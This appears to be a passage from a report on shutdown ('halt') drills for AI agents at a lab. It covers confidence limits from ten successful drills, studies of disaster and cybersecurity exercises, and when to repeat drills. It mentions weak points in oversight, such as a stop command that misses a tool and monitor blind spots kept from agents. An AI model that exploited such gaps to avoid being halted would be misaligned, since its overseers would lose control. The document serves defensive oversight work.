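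Without a sponsor, the team has to choose its readers carefully. The full record should go first to the owners of the faulty systems, then to everyone who took part and to the most junior manager who can order each repair. Someone with no stake in the result, such as the staff who prepare for security audits, should also get a copy so that the finding isn't lost if the five move to other jobs. Senior managers need only a quarterly list of overdue repairs, with one line on each. Details of blind spots should go in a restricted version that agents can't read.

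### What ten successes prove

Suppose a lab drills a halt ten times and it works every time. The true failure rate could still be high, because an unreliable procedure sometimes succeeds ten times in a row. If a halt fails with probability p, and the drills are independent, the chance of ten successes is (1 − p)¹⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

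p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a team runs ten drills without a failure, it can rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The real rate may be far lower, but ten drills are too few to show that. With one failure in the ten, the limit rises to about 39%.

| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
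| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A lab that drills every quarter needs almost 15 years to complete 59 drills. It can test the parts a machine can repeat 59 times much sooner, for example with a nightly job that checks whether the stop command works, but it can't automate the part where an engineer has to wake up and make a decision.

Even the 26% assumes that real emergencies resemble the drills. As *Risk Mitigation Measures Captured by a Tertiary Hospital's Disaster Simulation* puts it, a simulation can only approximate a disaster. Suppose a quarter of real emergencies happen under conditions that no drill has covered, such as a broken login service. The halt might fail every time in that quarter, so the limit becomes

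0.75 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.44

The system also changes between drills. If the lab replaced its scheduler after the seventh drill, only the last three successes apply to the new scheduler, and three successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

These calculations concern how reliable an intervention is, not whether practice makes people better at carrying it out. The best study of whether practice helps would compare how trained and untrained teams perform in a later emergency, but most research falls well short of that.

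*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) examines what predicts success within an exercise. The study covered 23 teams, with 76 participants, in five sessions of about 90 minutes each in the Czech Republic and Estonia. The researchers ranked each task by the thinking it required, from remembering a fact to creating something new, and ranked the teams' emails on the same scale. The odds of completing a task fell by about 35% for each step of mismatch between the task and the emails. An engineer who replies "Thanks for the info" to an alert that needs investigating would be an example of such a mismatch.

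The effect was real but small, since the mismatch and the level of thinking together explained about 4% of the variation in results. The researchers also treated tasks with no email as the worst kind of mismatch, although many were simple jobs, such as blocking an address, that didn't need one. A computer model that used the teams' messages and logged actions predicted results better. Given one completed and one missed task, it would rank the completed one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

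Borchers and colleagues describe their results as correlational, and they didn't test whether successful teams handled anything better afterwards. The milestone study by Švábenský and colleagues used the same 23 teams, so it isn't independent support.

There is little earlier research on cybersecurity tabletops. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 papers and kept 14. Three dealt with assessing the participants, and six evaluated the exercise itself, but none of the six reported a specific research method for that evaluation.

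*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes two randomised experiments on related training. One assigned 144 students to either an existing hands-on exercise for security analysts or a redesigned version. The redesign took less time and taught students equally well, but the trial had no group without an exercise. In the other, employees who received game-like phishing training during their ordinary work for several weeks became better than a control group at spotting and avoiding phishing. This is good evidence that frequent practice can improve an individual skill, but much weaker evidence that a group benefits from rehearsing a halt twice a year.

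Hospital research is closer to a lab's situation. Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues put four Swiss hospital pharmacies through two simulated disasters each, at least four months apart, in *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* (2022). Assessors marked each expected action as done or not done. The average share done rose from 69% in the first simulation to 84% in the second, and every pharmacy improved by 13 to 17 percentage points.

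The average time to gather a crisis team also fell, from 23 minutes to 5. The 23 minutes covers only the three pharmacies that gathered a team the first time, which took 50, 15 and 5 minutes. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from one slow pharmacy, and the average leaves out the most serious failure, a fourth pharmacy that never gathered a team the first time.

The study measured what people did, which is its main strength. But it had no control group, and all four pharmacies faced the road accident first and the terrorist attack second, so the second scenario may have been easier to score well on. One of the four assessors at each site was the pharmacy's own chief. Three of the pharmacies wrote their first disaster plans between the exercises, so nobody can separate the effect of practice from that of the plan. The fourth, which already had a plan, gathered its team in 5 minutes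 in the first exercise but carried out only 71% of the expected actions, about the same as the others.

The most relevant study of a real emergency is by Skryabina and colleagues. In March 2017, health staff in Manchester held a tabletop and a live exercise on mass casualties. On 22 May, a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The researchers later surveyed 86 people, nearly all of whom had responded to that attack. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their training higher for preparing them than the other 50 did (3.61 versus 3.06). But the two groups rated their own performance about equally (4.06 and 3.94), and chance could easily explain the difference.

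The equal ratings don't prove that the exercises failed. Some staff who had missed the exercises said colleagues who had attended helped them, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. One interviewee had learned in an exercise to keep operating theatres free for head injuries and believed this saved lives. Of those who attended the live exercise, 86% said it had made a difference, compared with 38% of those who attended the tabletop, though some people attended both. The findings rest on what volunteers remembered and believed months later, though Skryabina and colleagues call them "strong objective evidence". Nobody measured how well the two groups had treated patients.

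*Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and describes such exercises as an excellent tool, but recommends evaluating them more rigorously. Chambers and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, which relied largely on feedback from participants and reflections from organisers. Only two of the studies gave enough detail to pass every quality check.

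None of these studies took place at an AI lab. They give a lab fair reason to expect that a second drill will go better than the first and that staff will feel better prepared, but much less reason to expect a particular improvement in a real emergency. The case for drills at a lab rests more on the system faults they expose, such as a stop command that misses one tool, because a drill can reveal these even if it doesn't improve people's skills.

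### Two objections

**Drills can create false confidence.** The Manchester survey is consistent with this, since people who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared but didn't rate their performance any higher. A lab's executives might also read "ten successful drills" and approve something riskier than they otherwise would.

But a lab without drills also has confidence, based on an untested runbook. The Swiss pharmacy had a written plan, but its 71% limited how confident it could reasonably be. A drill can also correct confidence if participants write down their estimates first. In drill 7, the team expected every agent to stop within 5 minutes, and the last one took 22. If the gap between estimates and results shrinks over several drills, people are learning what their system can do.

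The objection still applies to a series of easy drills and to reports that leave out the limits. The summary for executives should therefore give the 26% alongside the ten successes and list what nobody has tested.

**Drills use up goodwill that a small team needs for other things.** This objection is harder to answer because other teams have to make many of the repairs. If each quarterly drill produces three repairs for other teams, the team of five will make 12 requests a year, on top of whatever else it needs from the same people.

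Google's experience suggests that goodwill can also grow. Krishnan told the panel that the best predictor of a department's cooperation was how it had treated earlier failures. Departments that had looked for causes were almost always eager to take part, while those that had looked for someone to blame were reluctant. Twenty times as many teams were writing tests as five years earlier. But Google's programme had a vice president's support, so the five can't count on the same growth.

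They can ask for fewer repairs, starting with the one that saves the most time or closes the most routes, and do as much of the work as they can themselves. They should also be willing to postpone a drill, for example when they are about to ask the logging team to help extend the monitor to evaluations, which probably matters more. Both requests are easier to make after a recent failure. Jesse Robbins advises people at reluctant companies to watch for failures that support the case for a small experiment, because complacency builds when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

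### When to repeat a drill

Health services provide some starting points for how often to hold drills. Skryabina and colleagues report that NHS England requires hospitals to test emergency communications every six months and hold a tabletop every year and a major live exercise every three years. A Saudi pilot study, *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, suggests drills twice a year. One Manchester responder panicked for a couple of minutes before finding an action card and falling back on the training, and doubted it would have gone as well six months after the exercise.

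A lab's systems change faster than a hospital's. The five might send a test event through the monitor every week, hold a dry run every quarter and a tabletop twice a year, and take part in one live game day a year. This schedule is a judgement, not a research finding, and the team should adjust it if repeat drills keep revealing new faults or stop revealing any.

Some changes should prompt a drill without waiting for the next date. Chambers and colleagues found that organisers need more guidance on such triggers. For a lab, they might include the following:

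| Change | What may have stopped working | Smallest useful repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The monitor may misjudge its behaviour, and access rules may not cover it | A test event, and a check of every route |
| A new platform or tool for starting agents | The stop command may not reach it | A dry run with a few planted jobs |
| A departed expert | Knowledge or permissions that only they had | Someone else follows the runbook alone |
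| A reorganisation | Alerts and requests for approval may go to a team that no longer exists | A test alert and a phone call |
| A finished repair | The repair may not work, or may have broken something else | The part of the drill that failed |
| A real incident or near miss | An assumption behind the runbook | A tabletop based on what happened |

The team can often test how it would cope with an expert's departure before it happens. It can schedule the dry run for a week when the expert is on holiday, write down every point at which somebody wanted to call the expert, and go through the list with them when they return.
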